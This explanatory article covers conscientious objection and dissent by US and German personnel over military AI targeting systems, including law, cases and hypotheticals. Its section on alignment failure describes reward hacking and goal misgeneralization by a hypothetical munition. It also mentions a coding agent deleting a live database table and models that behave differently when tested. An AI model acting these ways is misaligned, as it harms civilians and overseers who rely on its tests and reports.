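# Conscientious Objection and Dissent in Military AI Programs

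## What counts as objecting to a military AI program

Conscientious objection, in everyday speech, is a refusal to take part in something for reasons of conscience. The US armed forces define it more narrowly, and most people who think a military artificial intelligence (AI) system is wrong or unsafe fall outside the legal definition. They may still refuse an order, dispute a decision while taking part in a review, complain to an official outside their own office, talk to the press, or leave. This wider group of acts is usually called dissent. The consequences of each act depend a good deal on whether the person is in uniform, works for the government as a civilian, or works for a contractor. The issue became more pressing on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and US forces used AI to help choose targets on a larger scale than they had attempted before.

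### An analyst who distrusts the list

On the first day of that war, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher count, which KEYT reports as 168 children and 14 adults. US records listed the site as a naval facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but that tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

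That analyst had not objected to anything. The note recorded a fact and never reached anyone who could act on it. A hypothetical colleague in the spring of 2026 is using the Maven Smart System, the Palantir targeting platform that US Central Command used against Iran. According to Air Force Times, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets within the system by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The colleague thinks three buildings near the top of the list look civilian, and she has begun to distrust the ranking in general.

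She can start by disagreeing in the course of her job. She can decline to endorse the targets, write down why, and ask for a second look. That could include target vetting, an optional step in US targeting doctrine that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Some staff can disagree through formal reviews. Before forces field a weapon, lawyers review whether it can be used within the law of armed conflict (the international rules on how war may be fought), and testers report on whether a system works. Repeatedly raising a concern with superiors also counts as objecting. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel whom Schogol (2026) interviewed about AI weapons in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, had pressed his chain of command to investigate a deadly 2019 US airstrike in Syria.

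Disagreement of this kind takes time, and there was little during the Iran campaign. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That average overstates the time pressure, since many analysts work in parallel and planners choose fixed sites well ahead. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September went further, saying that a human's approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that involve AI.

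If her superiors overrule her, the analyst can refuse the particular order and continue to serve. A service member who does this commits a crime if the order is lawful. The safest ground for refusal is that the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning its illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary sense and understanding. Distrust of a ranking will seldom meet that standard.

She can also complain outside the chain of command, to an inspector general or a member of Congress. An inspector general investigates wrongdoing, waste or mismanagement and does not answer to her commander. Members of Congress can make their own inquiries. A complaint to either is normally a protected communication, which means the law forbids reprisal (taking or threatening an unfavorable personnel action because she spoke up). She has far weaker protection if she goes to a newspaper, and she risks prison if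 she hands over classified material.

An analyst who objects to the work can leave it by resigning, if her terms of service allow it, or, if she is a service member, she can apply for recognition as a conscientious objector. The Department of Defense's *Conscientious Objectors* (2017) reserves that status for people opposed to "participation in war in any form" whose belief is firm, fixed, sincere and deeply held. An analyst who would return to the work if the software were better does not qualify, because she is a selective objector, someone who objects only to a particular war, weapon or task.

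Leaving may settle the analyst's conscience, but it does nothing about the three buildings unless she also tells someone about them, and the software will go on ranking targets for her replacement. Anyone worried about a system's safety rather than their own part in it has more reason to use the review, the complaint or the press.

### Uniform, civil service and contract

An Army sergeant, a civilian employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency or a Palantir engineer might do the same analyst's job, but their options for objecting differ as follows.

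| | Service member | Civilian employee | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious objector status | Open to those who object to all war | No such status; can ask for other duties | No such status; can ask the employer for other work |
| Refusing one task | Court-martial possible if the order was lawful | Discipline up to dismissal, with protection if the order would break the law | Discipline or dismissal by the company |
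| Disagreeing in a review | Depends on rank and post | Depends on post | Depends on what the contract lets the company see and say |
| Complaint to an inspector general or Congress | Military whistleblower law applies | Civil service whistleblower law applies | A separate law for contractors applies |
| Going public | Military discipline; prison if the material is classified | Loss of job and clearance; prison if the material is classified | Loss of job and clearance; prison if the material is classified |
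| Resigning | Needs the service's permission | At any time | At any time, though the company stays bound by its contract |

The bottom row shows the most important difference, which is the freedom to quit. A civilian can resign and leave within weeks, but a service member who walks away commits an offense under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which contains the military's criminal law. Article 86 punishes absence without leave, which includes failing to appear at the appointed place of duty. Article 85 punishes desertion, which includes leaving with the intent to stay away permanently and quitting one's unit "to avoid hazardous duty or to shirk important service." Officers can offer to resign, but an officer who submits a resignation and leaves for good before receiving notice that it has been accepted is also guilty of desertion. A court-martial can punish desertion with death in time of war,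 and with any lesser punishment in peacetime. Both articles apply only to members of the armed forces.

A soldier who wants to leave before the end of an obligated term needs someone else's approval. Conscientious objector status is one of the few lawful grounds for leaving early, and the Defense Department's instruction says only that a service "may" grant it, based on its own judgment of the facts. The applicant must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. If the application succeeds, the soldier is either discharged (Class 1-O) or transferred to non-combatant duty (Class 1-A-O).

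At a contractor, the company itself can also object. Anthropic tried to enforce limits on what the military could do with Claude. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that afterward, on May 1, the department raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A firm can refuse without risking anyone's imprisonment, but with seven others cleared for the same networks, the military may simply get the same work from another supplier.

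On September 5, 2025, President Trump restored "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, which officials may use in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* explains that officially changing the name would take an act of Congress. Statutes and most of the rules that matter to an objector still refer to the Department of Defense.

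### The systems people object to

The amount of AI the department has depends partly on how it is counted. Department officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that a use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so one product may account for several. The department defines AI broadly, as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, drawing conclusions or taking action.

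A definition that wide covers things that worry nobody. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems by use and argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. They want people to name the system they mean instead of debating "AI". This is practical advice for an objector, because an investigator can check a complaint that a named tool ranks buildings using seven-year-old imagery, but has nothing to examine in a complaint that "the AI" is dangerous.

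Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions and leave the decision to a person. Maven, which the department started in 2017, is one of these systems. Its software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Wood and colleagues list others, including harm to more civilians and a loss of meaningful human control.

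An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some weapons need a human operator until the last stretch of the attack and then finish alone, for instance because the radio link has dropped. Others run a whole engagement or coordinate a swarm. The idea is older than AI. Korsak gave Schogol the early example of the land mine, which cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once in place. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Schogol there is a difference between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. That difference is less clear in practice when a person approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

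General-purpose language models are newer to military use. Kane and Chaudhry point out that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed after testing, while these models do many tasks and keep changing, so a test result goes out of date. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which the models of the time gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Current models are much stronger, so these figures don't describe them, but the range was wide enough that good performance on one job told a user little about performance on the next. The department's January 2026 AI strategy nonetheless requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release.

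The use cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which refers to programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Much of the rest is logistics, maintenance and office work, where a dissenter is more likely to complain about waste than about killing.

### Alignment failure

Most objections to military AI systems concern what people do with them. Another worry is alignment failure, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behavior and outputs are consistent with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Its example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something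 to attack. The drone has to respect no-strike zones and cease-fires, and should not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorization.

Such a failure can begin in training. Suppose developers train the munition's software on simulated missions and reward it for each enemy radar it destroys. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what commanders want, which is to destroy the radars inside a set boundary and nothing else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain such rewards. If the simulations never place a radar beyond the boundary, the software has no chance to learn that the boundary matters, yet it passes every test. In combat, once the last radar inside the boundary is gone, the munition crosses it and destroys a radar parked beside a hospital, even though its navigation, camera and warhead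 all work correctly.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: the system learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere. In the related case of reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way the designers did not want, such as by striking cheap decoys that the scoring counts as radars. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, names both as sources of misaligned behavior. Some of the experts doubted that AI has goals of its own at all, and one attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model." Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database while working through its own checklist for a task a human had set. The definition requires only that the system's conduct be directed at something its users did not intend, so it applies whether or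 not AI has goals in a deeper sense, and the system need not be hostile.

The hospital could suffer the same damage for different reasons. In an ordinary malfunction, the munition is aiming at the right target but fails because satellite navigation drops out or because a camera trained in clear weather doesn't work in fog. In a case of misuse, a person uses a working system for an unauthorized purpose, for example by entering a personal enemy's house as a radar site. If a commander knowingly orders an attack on the hospital, the wrong is the unlawful order, and a munition that worked exactly as its user intended would carry it out.

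On present evidence, the Minab strike was none of these, nor was it an alignment failure. The reports that O'Connor collects mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon has still not released its findings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people familiar with the targeting, who said the compound had probably been on a Central Command target list for years. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear. An outdated record explains the error without assuming that a system had the wrong objective.

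Browne and Bailey use a broader definition that also counts biased output and invented facts as alignment problems. The narrower sense is more useful to an objector, because the evidence differs for each kind of problem. An unlawful order has an author and a date, and engineers can often reproduce a malfunction on a test range, but a misaligned system may pass its tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the most advanced models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behavior. The analyst using Maven can't tell whether a strange ranking comes from an old database entry, a plain error or something the model picked up in training. She can honestly report only that three of the buildings look civilian.

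## Conscientious objector status and why objecting to AI alone does not qualify

Officials who review an application for conscientious objector status examine the applicant's beliefs. They do not have to determine whether the war or weapon she objects to is as bad as she thinks. They follow Instruction 1300.06, which the Department of Defense reissued in July 2017 and which each service carries out through its own regulations.

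### From application to decision

The applicant begins with a written statement that lists her schools, her jobs and her parents' religion. In it she describes the belief that conflicts with her service, how she came to hold it, and when it became incompatible with her duties. She must also choose between discharge (1-O), for people who oppose all military service in war, and non-combatant work (1-A-O), for people who oppose only combat training and combat duty. Her belief can be moral rather than religious if it has directed her life as strongly as religion directs a believer's, but it does not qualify if it rests solely on "policy, pragmatism, expediency, or political views."

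The 2017 revision dropped the questions that asked applicants directly for evidence of their convictions, although applicants still carry the burden of proof. Bill Galvin, a longtime counselor at the Center on Conscience and War, a nonprofit that helps people apply, warned that this change could cause applicants to fail unless they had good advice. When he wrote, the services' own forms still included the questions.

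A chaplain then interviews the applicant and writes an opinion on her sincerity and the depth of her conviction. Nothing she tells the chaplain is confidential. A psychologist, psychiatrist or other mental health professional also examines her for any condition that calls for treatment or some other medical outcome.

Next, a commander appoints an investigating officer from outside the applicant's chain of command, who must be at least an Army captain or the equivalent, or a senior warrant officer. The investigator holds an informal hearing, with oral testimony under oath. The applicant can bring witnesses, question anyone else who testifies and hire a lawyer at her own expense. The investigator then recommends Class 1-O, Class 1-A-O or refusal. The applicant gets a copy of the file and can write a rebuttal before it moves up the chain of command. The head of her military department, such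 as the Secretary of the Army, makes the final decision, and can let senior commanders approve applications but not refuse them. A refusal must include reasons. If she applies again on the same grounds, the service can return the application without acting on it.

Applying does not release her from duty while she waits. Commanders must make every practicable effort to give her work that conflicts least with her beliefs, but unless her service has a more generous rule, she must still do the work they assign and obey transfer orders. NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* (2026) reports that an applicant is immediately taken off the duties she objects to. Galvin told NPR that he knew of several people who had recently avoided deployment to the Middle East by applying. Commanders may often grant such relief, but the department's rules don't guarantee it.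 If she refuses orders in the meantime, the service can discipline her and suspend her application. If she is discharged as an objector who refused to perform military duty, she will also lose almost all veterans' benefits for that period of service.

### All wars or none

The requirement to oppose "war in any form" comes from the draft law, and the Supreme Court settled its meaning in 1971 in *Gillette v. United States*, which decided two cases together. Guy Gillette, who had failed to report for the draft, was willing to fight in defense of the country or in a United Nations peacekeeping operation but considered the Vietnam War unjust. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, had finished infantry training in the Army before he concluded that going to Vietnam would violate his religious duty to stay out of unjust wars. Both men lost, although the courts did not question their sincerity.

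Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, read the law as covering only people who oppose taking part in all wars. He rejected a reading in which the law's phrase "in any form" modifies "participation", so that someone who refused every kind of role in one particular war would qualify. He did so because the same law let some objectors serve as non-combatants, which would make little sense if every objector had to refuse every role. An objector can still qualify if he would use force to defend himself or his family, but he cannot qualify by objecting only to particular wars.

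The Court also held that the Constitution did not require an exemption for selective objectors, mainly because one would be hard to run fairly. People can object to a war for countless reasons, and events can remove those reasons within months. An exemption might also favor applicants who were "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled." A footnote lists possible grounds for objecting to a particular war, including "whether certain weapons should be used at all." The justices therefore knew that some objections concerned weapons when they declined to protect anything narrower than opposition to all war. Marshall added that Congress could reasonably have chosen to exempt selective objectors, but it has never done so.

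### An officer who objects only to autonomous weapons

Suppose an Air Force captain writes software for an autonomous attack drone. After years of thought, she believes that no machine should decide to kill a person, but she would willingly serve in a squadron whose pilots choose what to bomb. An investigating officer will ask about that, and if she answers honestly, her claim will fail because she is prepared to take part in war. *Gillette* requires an objector to reject every form of war, so she could not save her claim by arguing that autonomous warfare is a form of war and that she rejects it absolutely.

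Class 1-A-O does not fit her either. It is for people who oppose all combat duty, and the department's definition of combat duty has little to do with AI. A person serving on an armed ship or in a combat zone counts as a non-combatant unless "personally and directly involved in the operation of weapons." Someone who trains a target-recognition model in an office may never operate a weapon. The department requires that some non-combatant assignments be acceptable to the objector. This might let her turn down such work, but only after the service has accepted that she opposes combat in general.

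Working on the drone could still lead the captain from objecting to killing by machines to objecting to all killing in war, a belief that does qualify. Applicants have to explain what changed their minds, and the department forbids refusing an otherwise eligible person just because her objection also influences her views on government policy. Joy Metzler, an Air Force engineer whom The War Horse profiled in 2025, followed a similar path. US support for Israel's bombing of Gaza first troubled her, and she soon objected to supporting the military in any capacity. On her counselors' advice, she avoided arguing about whether she would have fought in the Second World War. After an eight-month process, she was discharged as a conscientious objector in April 2025, owing more than $150,000 for her education at the Air Force Academy.

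The outcome is less certain for a captain who refuses to fight in any future American war because she expects all of them to involve autonomous weapons. She opposes every war in which she could actually serve, but she would have no objection if the weapons disappeared. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in Negre's case, quoted a comparable view from Cardinal Ottaviani, who wrote after the Second World War that modern wars could never meet the conditions of a just war. A Catholic who accepts that view would refuse every real war while believing that a just war is possible in theory. An investigating officer might likewise treat the captain's belief as an objection to all real wars, or might decide that she objects only to a weapons policy. The officer would be much more likely to decide that she objects to a policy if she said she would return to combat duty once the Air Force scrapped the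 drones.

Timing can count against her too. *Conscientious Objection in the US Military*, a 2026 overview from Military.com, notes that a claim made close to a deployment may attract closer scrutiny, and that volunteering for weapons training can cast doubt on an applicant's sincerity. The captain would have to explain her years on the drone program. She also can't say that she always believed this, because U.S. Army rules, for example, make it a ground for refusal if a qualifying objection was already fixed before enlistment.

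For someone with her views, a transfer is more realistic than an application for objector status. Steve Woolford, who counsels service members at Quaker House, told NPR that he talks callers who are not pacifists through options such as reassignment or medical separation. A commander with another job to offer can move the captain off the drone program without a hearing, and she doesn't have to prove anything about her attitude to war. But the commander can also refuse, or move her back later, and she can't contest either decision under the objector rules. She may be tempted to cite personal reasons so the request is easier to grant, but then the program also loses what she knows about the drone's faults.

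### Who has applied since the Iran war began

Interest in objector status rose sharply after the war with Iran began. Mike Prysner, executive director of the Center on Conscience and War, said in May that more than 100 service members had become clients since March, compared with roughly 50 in a usual year, as Mann-Shafir (2026) reports in *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis of Conscience*. NPR put the number of new clients in March alone at more than 80, with 12 on the busiest day. Prysner also told WUFT (2026) that the center had taken hundreds of calls from active-duty personnel who opposed the war. These figures count inquiries and clients, not completed or approved applications, and even 100 clients are very few in a force of more than 1.3 million.

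The callers reportedly objected to the war and to other recent uses of force. Nearly all of those who spoke to Galvin mentioned the strike on the Minab school. Counseling groups also described growing concern about US attacks on boats that the government says carry drugs, according to MS NOW's *Troops fighting against Iran and alleged drug smugglers* (2026). Many of Woolford's callers said they were willing to defend the country but distrusted how the government was using the military, a position that would disqualify them. Prysner described a broader objection in comments carried by The Real News Network, saying the war had made his clients realize they could never again take part in "any kind of U.S. military action." Even that objection may formally be too narrow, since applicants must oppose all wars, including those the United States does not fight.

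None of these accounts describes an applicant whose claim depends on an objection to AI, even though the military used AI to help choose targets in the same war. Applications are kept in personnel files, so such a case could exist without being publicly known.

Official counts are much smaller than the counselors' figures. A 2007 GAO study found that the services processed 425 applications between 2002 and 2006, approving 224 and denying 188. A decision took about seven months on average. The War Horse reports that the Army's busiest year in the past quarter century was 2005, after the invasion of Iraq, when it received 74 applications and approved 39. In 2024 it approved five and denied one. The Vietnam figures are much larger because men were trying to avoid conscription, and some 170,000 of them obtained deferments as objectors. If decisions still take about seven months, many of the applications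 from March 2026 would have waited until October or later.

### Major Pfaff's software

Florian Pfaff, a 48-year-old major and career soldier in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, won his case after objecting to one war and one piece of software. He was working on its SASPF software project when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. Two accounts of the software differ, and neither mentions AI. The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey* describes a program to integrate the forces' computer networks, while Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* describes software for a weapons system.

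Pfaff believed the invasion of Iraq was illegal and that his work might support it. Germany had sent no troops there, but its soldiers guarded US bases in Germany and its government let US military aircraft use its airspace, according to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005). His superior could not rule out that the software would assist German support for the war, and declined to discuss whether the war was legal. Pfaff took his doubts to a military chaplain, an army doctor and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. He also had a Bundeswehr hospital check his mental health. The week-long examination found no illness, according to the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group. He refused to continue the work.

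In February 2004 a military court found him guilty of misconduct and demoted him to captain. He appealed, and so did the lawyer for the armed forces, who wanted him dismissed from the service. On June 21, 2005, the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him and restored his rank.

Article 4 of the German constitution protects freedom of conscience in paragraph 1 and the right to refuse armed service in war in paragraph 3. The court held that a soldier who has never invoked paragraph 3 can rely on paragraph 1, even in military matters. Pfaff could therefore refuse a particular order while remaining a professional soldier who was willing in principle to fight.

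The judges then had to decide whether his refusal was a matter of conscience. Hebeler explains in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten* that German courts define a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person feels bound to follow and could not go against without real anguish. The judges found that Pfaff's refusal met this definition because he had struggled with the question for a long time and had asked many people to test his reasoning. They did not require him to be right, but they still spent almost thirty pages on the legality of the Iraq war and of German support for it, and concluded that both raised grave concerns under international law. Hebeler agrees with the verdict but thinks those pages did not belong in it, because even a far-fetched legal opinion can lead to a genuine conflict of conscience.

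The court attached duties to the right. A soldier must raise the conflict promptly, and his superiors must take it seriously and give him the relevant facts. Pfaff's superiors had avoided the legal questions, saying they were not competent to answer them, but the court found that answering was part of their job. In Hebeler's view, Pfaff won because of poor personnel management. Nobody seems to have checked whether the Bundeswehr could give him other work, which might have ended the dispute before it reached court.

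One critic of the ruling, cited by Hebeler, thought that Pfaff had shown only legal doubts. Another thought the functioning of the armed forces should outweigh conscience when a refusal did substantial harm. The defense ministry issued internal guidance that tried to narrow the judgment, according to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), a hostile account. The ministry argued that a future burden on someone's conscience had to be reasonably likely, not merely possible, and that people who volunteer for the military accept tighter limits as an occupational risk. But in the same guidance it told superiors to calm such conflicts and talk to the soldier in person.

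A German officer who refused to work on an autonomous weapon could invoke the same paragraph without proving that anything was wrong with the weapon. The ministry's point about likelihood could be a serious obstacle for people who build general-purpose software. An image-recognition model might sort spare parts one year and pick out vehicles to attack the next, and an engineer's superiors can seldom promise her how it will be used. In the United States, Pfaff's claim would have failed because he was willing to fight in other wars.

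### Whether the law should protect selective objection

Philosophers disagree about how responsible soldiers are for the wars they fight in. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer blames political leaders for starting an unjust war and holds soldiers responsible only for how they fight it. He argues that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, since most have little choice about serving and cannot easily check their government's reasons for war. Jeff McMahan disagrees in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that ignorance and pressure may excuse a soldier who fights for an unjust cause but do not make the killing permissible, just as a gang leader's threats would not give a robber the right to shoot a guard who fires back. If McMahan is right, a soldier may have a duty to refuse to fight in an unjust war. This is a strong reason to protect selective objectors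 by law, since a state could otherwise punish soldiers for doing what they ought to do.

David Estlund defends obedience on different grounds in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). When a democratic state decides on war through honest and reasonably careful procedures, he argues, its soldiers can be right to follow the decision even if it is mistaken, much as a jailer may rightly hold a prisoner he thinks is innocent. Because this defense depends on the quality of the procedures, it gives little support to an order to use a weapon that officials approved without examining it properly.

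Even on Walzer's account, the drone captain cannot leave the matter to politicians, because her objection is to how her side fights. She is also less able to plead ignorance than an infantryman wondering about the case for war, because she wrote part of the software and may know its faults better than the officials who approved it.

The military's argument against selective objection is mainly about discipline and fairness. Carrie Lee, a former professor at the US Army War College, told The War Horse that the armed forces cannot be "injecting every unique individual's own ethics into military orders." She considers the ability to separate professional duty from personal belief a hallmark of the profession. The Military.com overview says an exemption would make it harder to deploy forces consistently and could lead to unequal treatment of service members. In *Gillette*, the Supreme Court cited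 a government commission that had feared "a general theory of selective disobedience to law," although Marshall declined to rest the decision on such a broad concern.

These objections are stronger against someone who rejects a whole war than against someone who rejects one weapon. The Army can do little with a soldier who refuses any part in its current war, whereas the captain could do most other jobs in the Air Force. The fairness argument also came from the draft, under which another man might have to go in the objector's place. In a volunteer force, a colleague may have to take over the captain's work, but the government does not force anyone to join. However, recruits sign a statement that they have no objection to war, so the military can fairly say that they knew what they were agreeing to. That argument is weaker if the weapon did not exist when they signed.

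The Court's concern about changing facts is harder to answer, and software makes the problem worse because each update can change the facts. Suppose the captain objects because the drone mistakes farmers for fighters. The next update may fix that fault or introduce another, and each time someone would have to decide whether her objection still stood. If she instead believes that no machine should decide to kill, even an accurate one, her objection would survive any update. Congress could write a workable exemption for beliefs of that kind, but it would not cover an officer who accepts autonomous weapons in principle and objects to this one because it doesn't work.

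## Refusing an order under the laws of armed conflict

An officer who accepts autonomous weapons in principle, but thinks hers is faulty, cannot leave the service as a conscientious objector. She can still refuse a particular order to use it. Whether that refusal is a crime depends on whether the order was lawful, which a military judge decides later. Even a sincere objection based on conscience, religion or philosophy does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

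### Articles 90 and 92

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, deals with disobedience mainly in two articles. Article 90 punishes anyone who willfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. Prosecutors must show that the officer gave the command to the accused personally, and that the accused knew who had given it and disobeyed on purpose, so forgetting to comply does not violate this article. The maximum penalty is five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge in peacetime, and death in time of war.

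Article 92 is broader, covering violations of general orders and regulations, failure to obey any other lawful order that a person knows about and has a duty to obey, and dereliction of duty. According to Lawfare, general orders can come from a civilian such as the Secretary of the Army as well as from senior commanders. An operator who ignores a standing instruction to work through a list of targets would probably face a charge under Article 92. If she refuses her colonel's order to approve a particular target, prosecutors can use Article 90.

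Military courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at her peril. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one that directs a crime. To be lawful, an order must also come from an officer with authority to give it, serve a military purpose, and not violate the recipient's constitutional or statutory rights.

These conditions leave many cases open. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that an unlawful order is not exactly defined in the Uniform Code, the services' regulations or the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out trial rules and explains the offenses. Maurer, a former military lawyer, describes a drone operator told to fire on a boat that is allegedly carrying drugs. US forces carried out at least 35 such strikes in 2025, and most expert commentators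 concluded that they were illegal. Yet the order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and does not infringe the operator's own rights, so nothing in the manual's account of a superior officer's orders identifies it as unlawful.

Someone who refuses an order and turns out to be wrong about the law normally has no defense. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia because he believed the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest military court upheld the result in 2001. Steve Woolford, the counselor at Quaker House who also answers calls for the GI Rights Hotline, told The Virginian-Pilot that some callers hope for "a risk-free way to disobey." He said he cannot guarantee them any outcome when people disagree so widely about what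 is legal.

### When illegality is obvious

A service member who commits a crime under orders has a defense unless she knew the orders were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The leading case arose from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon there, said his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people, and the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973.

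His lawyers wanted a more forgiving test, based on what a person of the "commonest understanding" would know. The court saw no need to choose between the two tests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes the judges as saying that even "the most ignorant person in the United States Army in Vietnam" would have known that killing people who could not defend themselves was illegal.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. A person who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if she had a legal duty to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but many of its allies have.

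Both rules protect people who obeyed. They say little about people who refused, which produces a lopsided set of risks:

| The order was | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offense | Guilty of disobedience, even if she sincerely thought the order illegal |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defense, unless she knew it was unlawful | No offense, provided the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
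| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of any crime she commits in carrying it out | No offense |

In the middle row, where doubts about AI will usually fall, obedience is the safer choice. Maurer adds that the Uniform Code punishes disobedience of lawful orders but does not make it a separate crime to obey an unlawful one. He wants Congress to create that crime, define unlawful orders and make it an offense to issue one knowingly or recklessly. Gene Fidell, a military justice expert Maurer quotes, thought in 2020 that the law was "probably as clear as it can be," given how unpredictable military operations are. A definition would help more with orders that break a known rule than with orders whose legality depends on a fact such as what is inside a building.

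Maurer suspects, from his own experience, that people are least likely to question an order when it comes from someone of high rank, when the task is routine and when they trust the person giving it. He knows of no study that has tested this. If he is right, repetition alone makes operators of a targeting system less likely to question its recommendations, because someone who has accepted two hundred of them from approved software has little reason to treat the next one as unusual.

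### The rules on attack and the duty to report

The law of armed conflict sets three main rules for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

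Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, states these rules most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the three principles. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has also directed commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The rules require an attacker to decide reasonably and in good faith on the information available at the time, but they don't set a required percentage of certainty.

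Department of Defense Directive 2311.01, reissued in 2020, requires service members and civilian employees to report suspected violations. The department's contracts extend this duty to contractors who work with or accompany the forces. People normally report through the chain of command, but they can also go to military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general. A commander who finds the information credible must send the report up the chain, even without proof of a crime. An attack on a school could therefore require a report even if it later turned out to be an honest mistake.

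The directive covers incidents, though, and faulty software may not cause an incident until somebody is hurt. If an operator rejects a recommendation to bomb a clinic, no unlawful attack has occurred, so she may have nothing to report under the directive, even though the next operator could receive the same recommendation.

### Twenty seconds to approve a truck

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system marks a covered truck in a town as a mobile rocket launcher and recommends a strike to a lieutenant at a targeting desk. Her screen shows an overhead image, the word "high" for confidence and a timer with 20 seconds left, but not why the software chose the truck. Testers have told her unit that one recommendation in ten is wrong.

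An operator first needs to know what her orders are. If her commander told the desk to approve strike recommendations unless an operator sees a reason not to, she can withhold approval and still be following orders. If a colonel tells her to approve a strike on a particular truck now, she no longer has that discretion. Commanders who want operators to stop bad strikes can therefore help a good deal by wording orders to leave them discretion.

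She then has to decide how far the error rate applies to this truck. One in ten is an average, and the rate may vary widely from place to place. Suppose the testers checked 1,000 recommendations, 800 in open desert and 200 in towns, and found 16 errors in the desert and 84 in the towns. The overall rate is the one in ten she was given, but the software was wrong 2 percent of the time in the desert and 42 percent of the time in towns. Because the truck is in a town, the most useful question she could ask is how the software performs against vehicles in streets. She needs to ask it before her shift, since nobody will look it up in 20 seconds.

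If the lieutenant knows only the overall figure, she can't call the order manifestly unlawful. The colonel has told her to strike a rocket launcher, and she suspects it might be something else. A human spotter could also be wrong one time in ten, and few soldiers would think an order based on his report was criminal. Even the 42 percent figure would not make this an order to attack civilians, though it would support a different complaint, that somebody approved the software for use in towns without taking feasible steps to verify its targets. That approval may well be unlawful, but a person of ordinary sense in the lieutenant's position would not necessarily see that.

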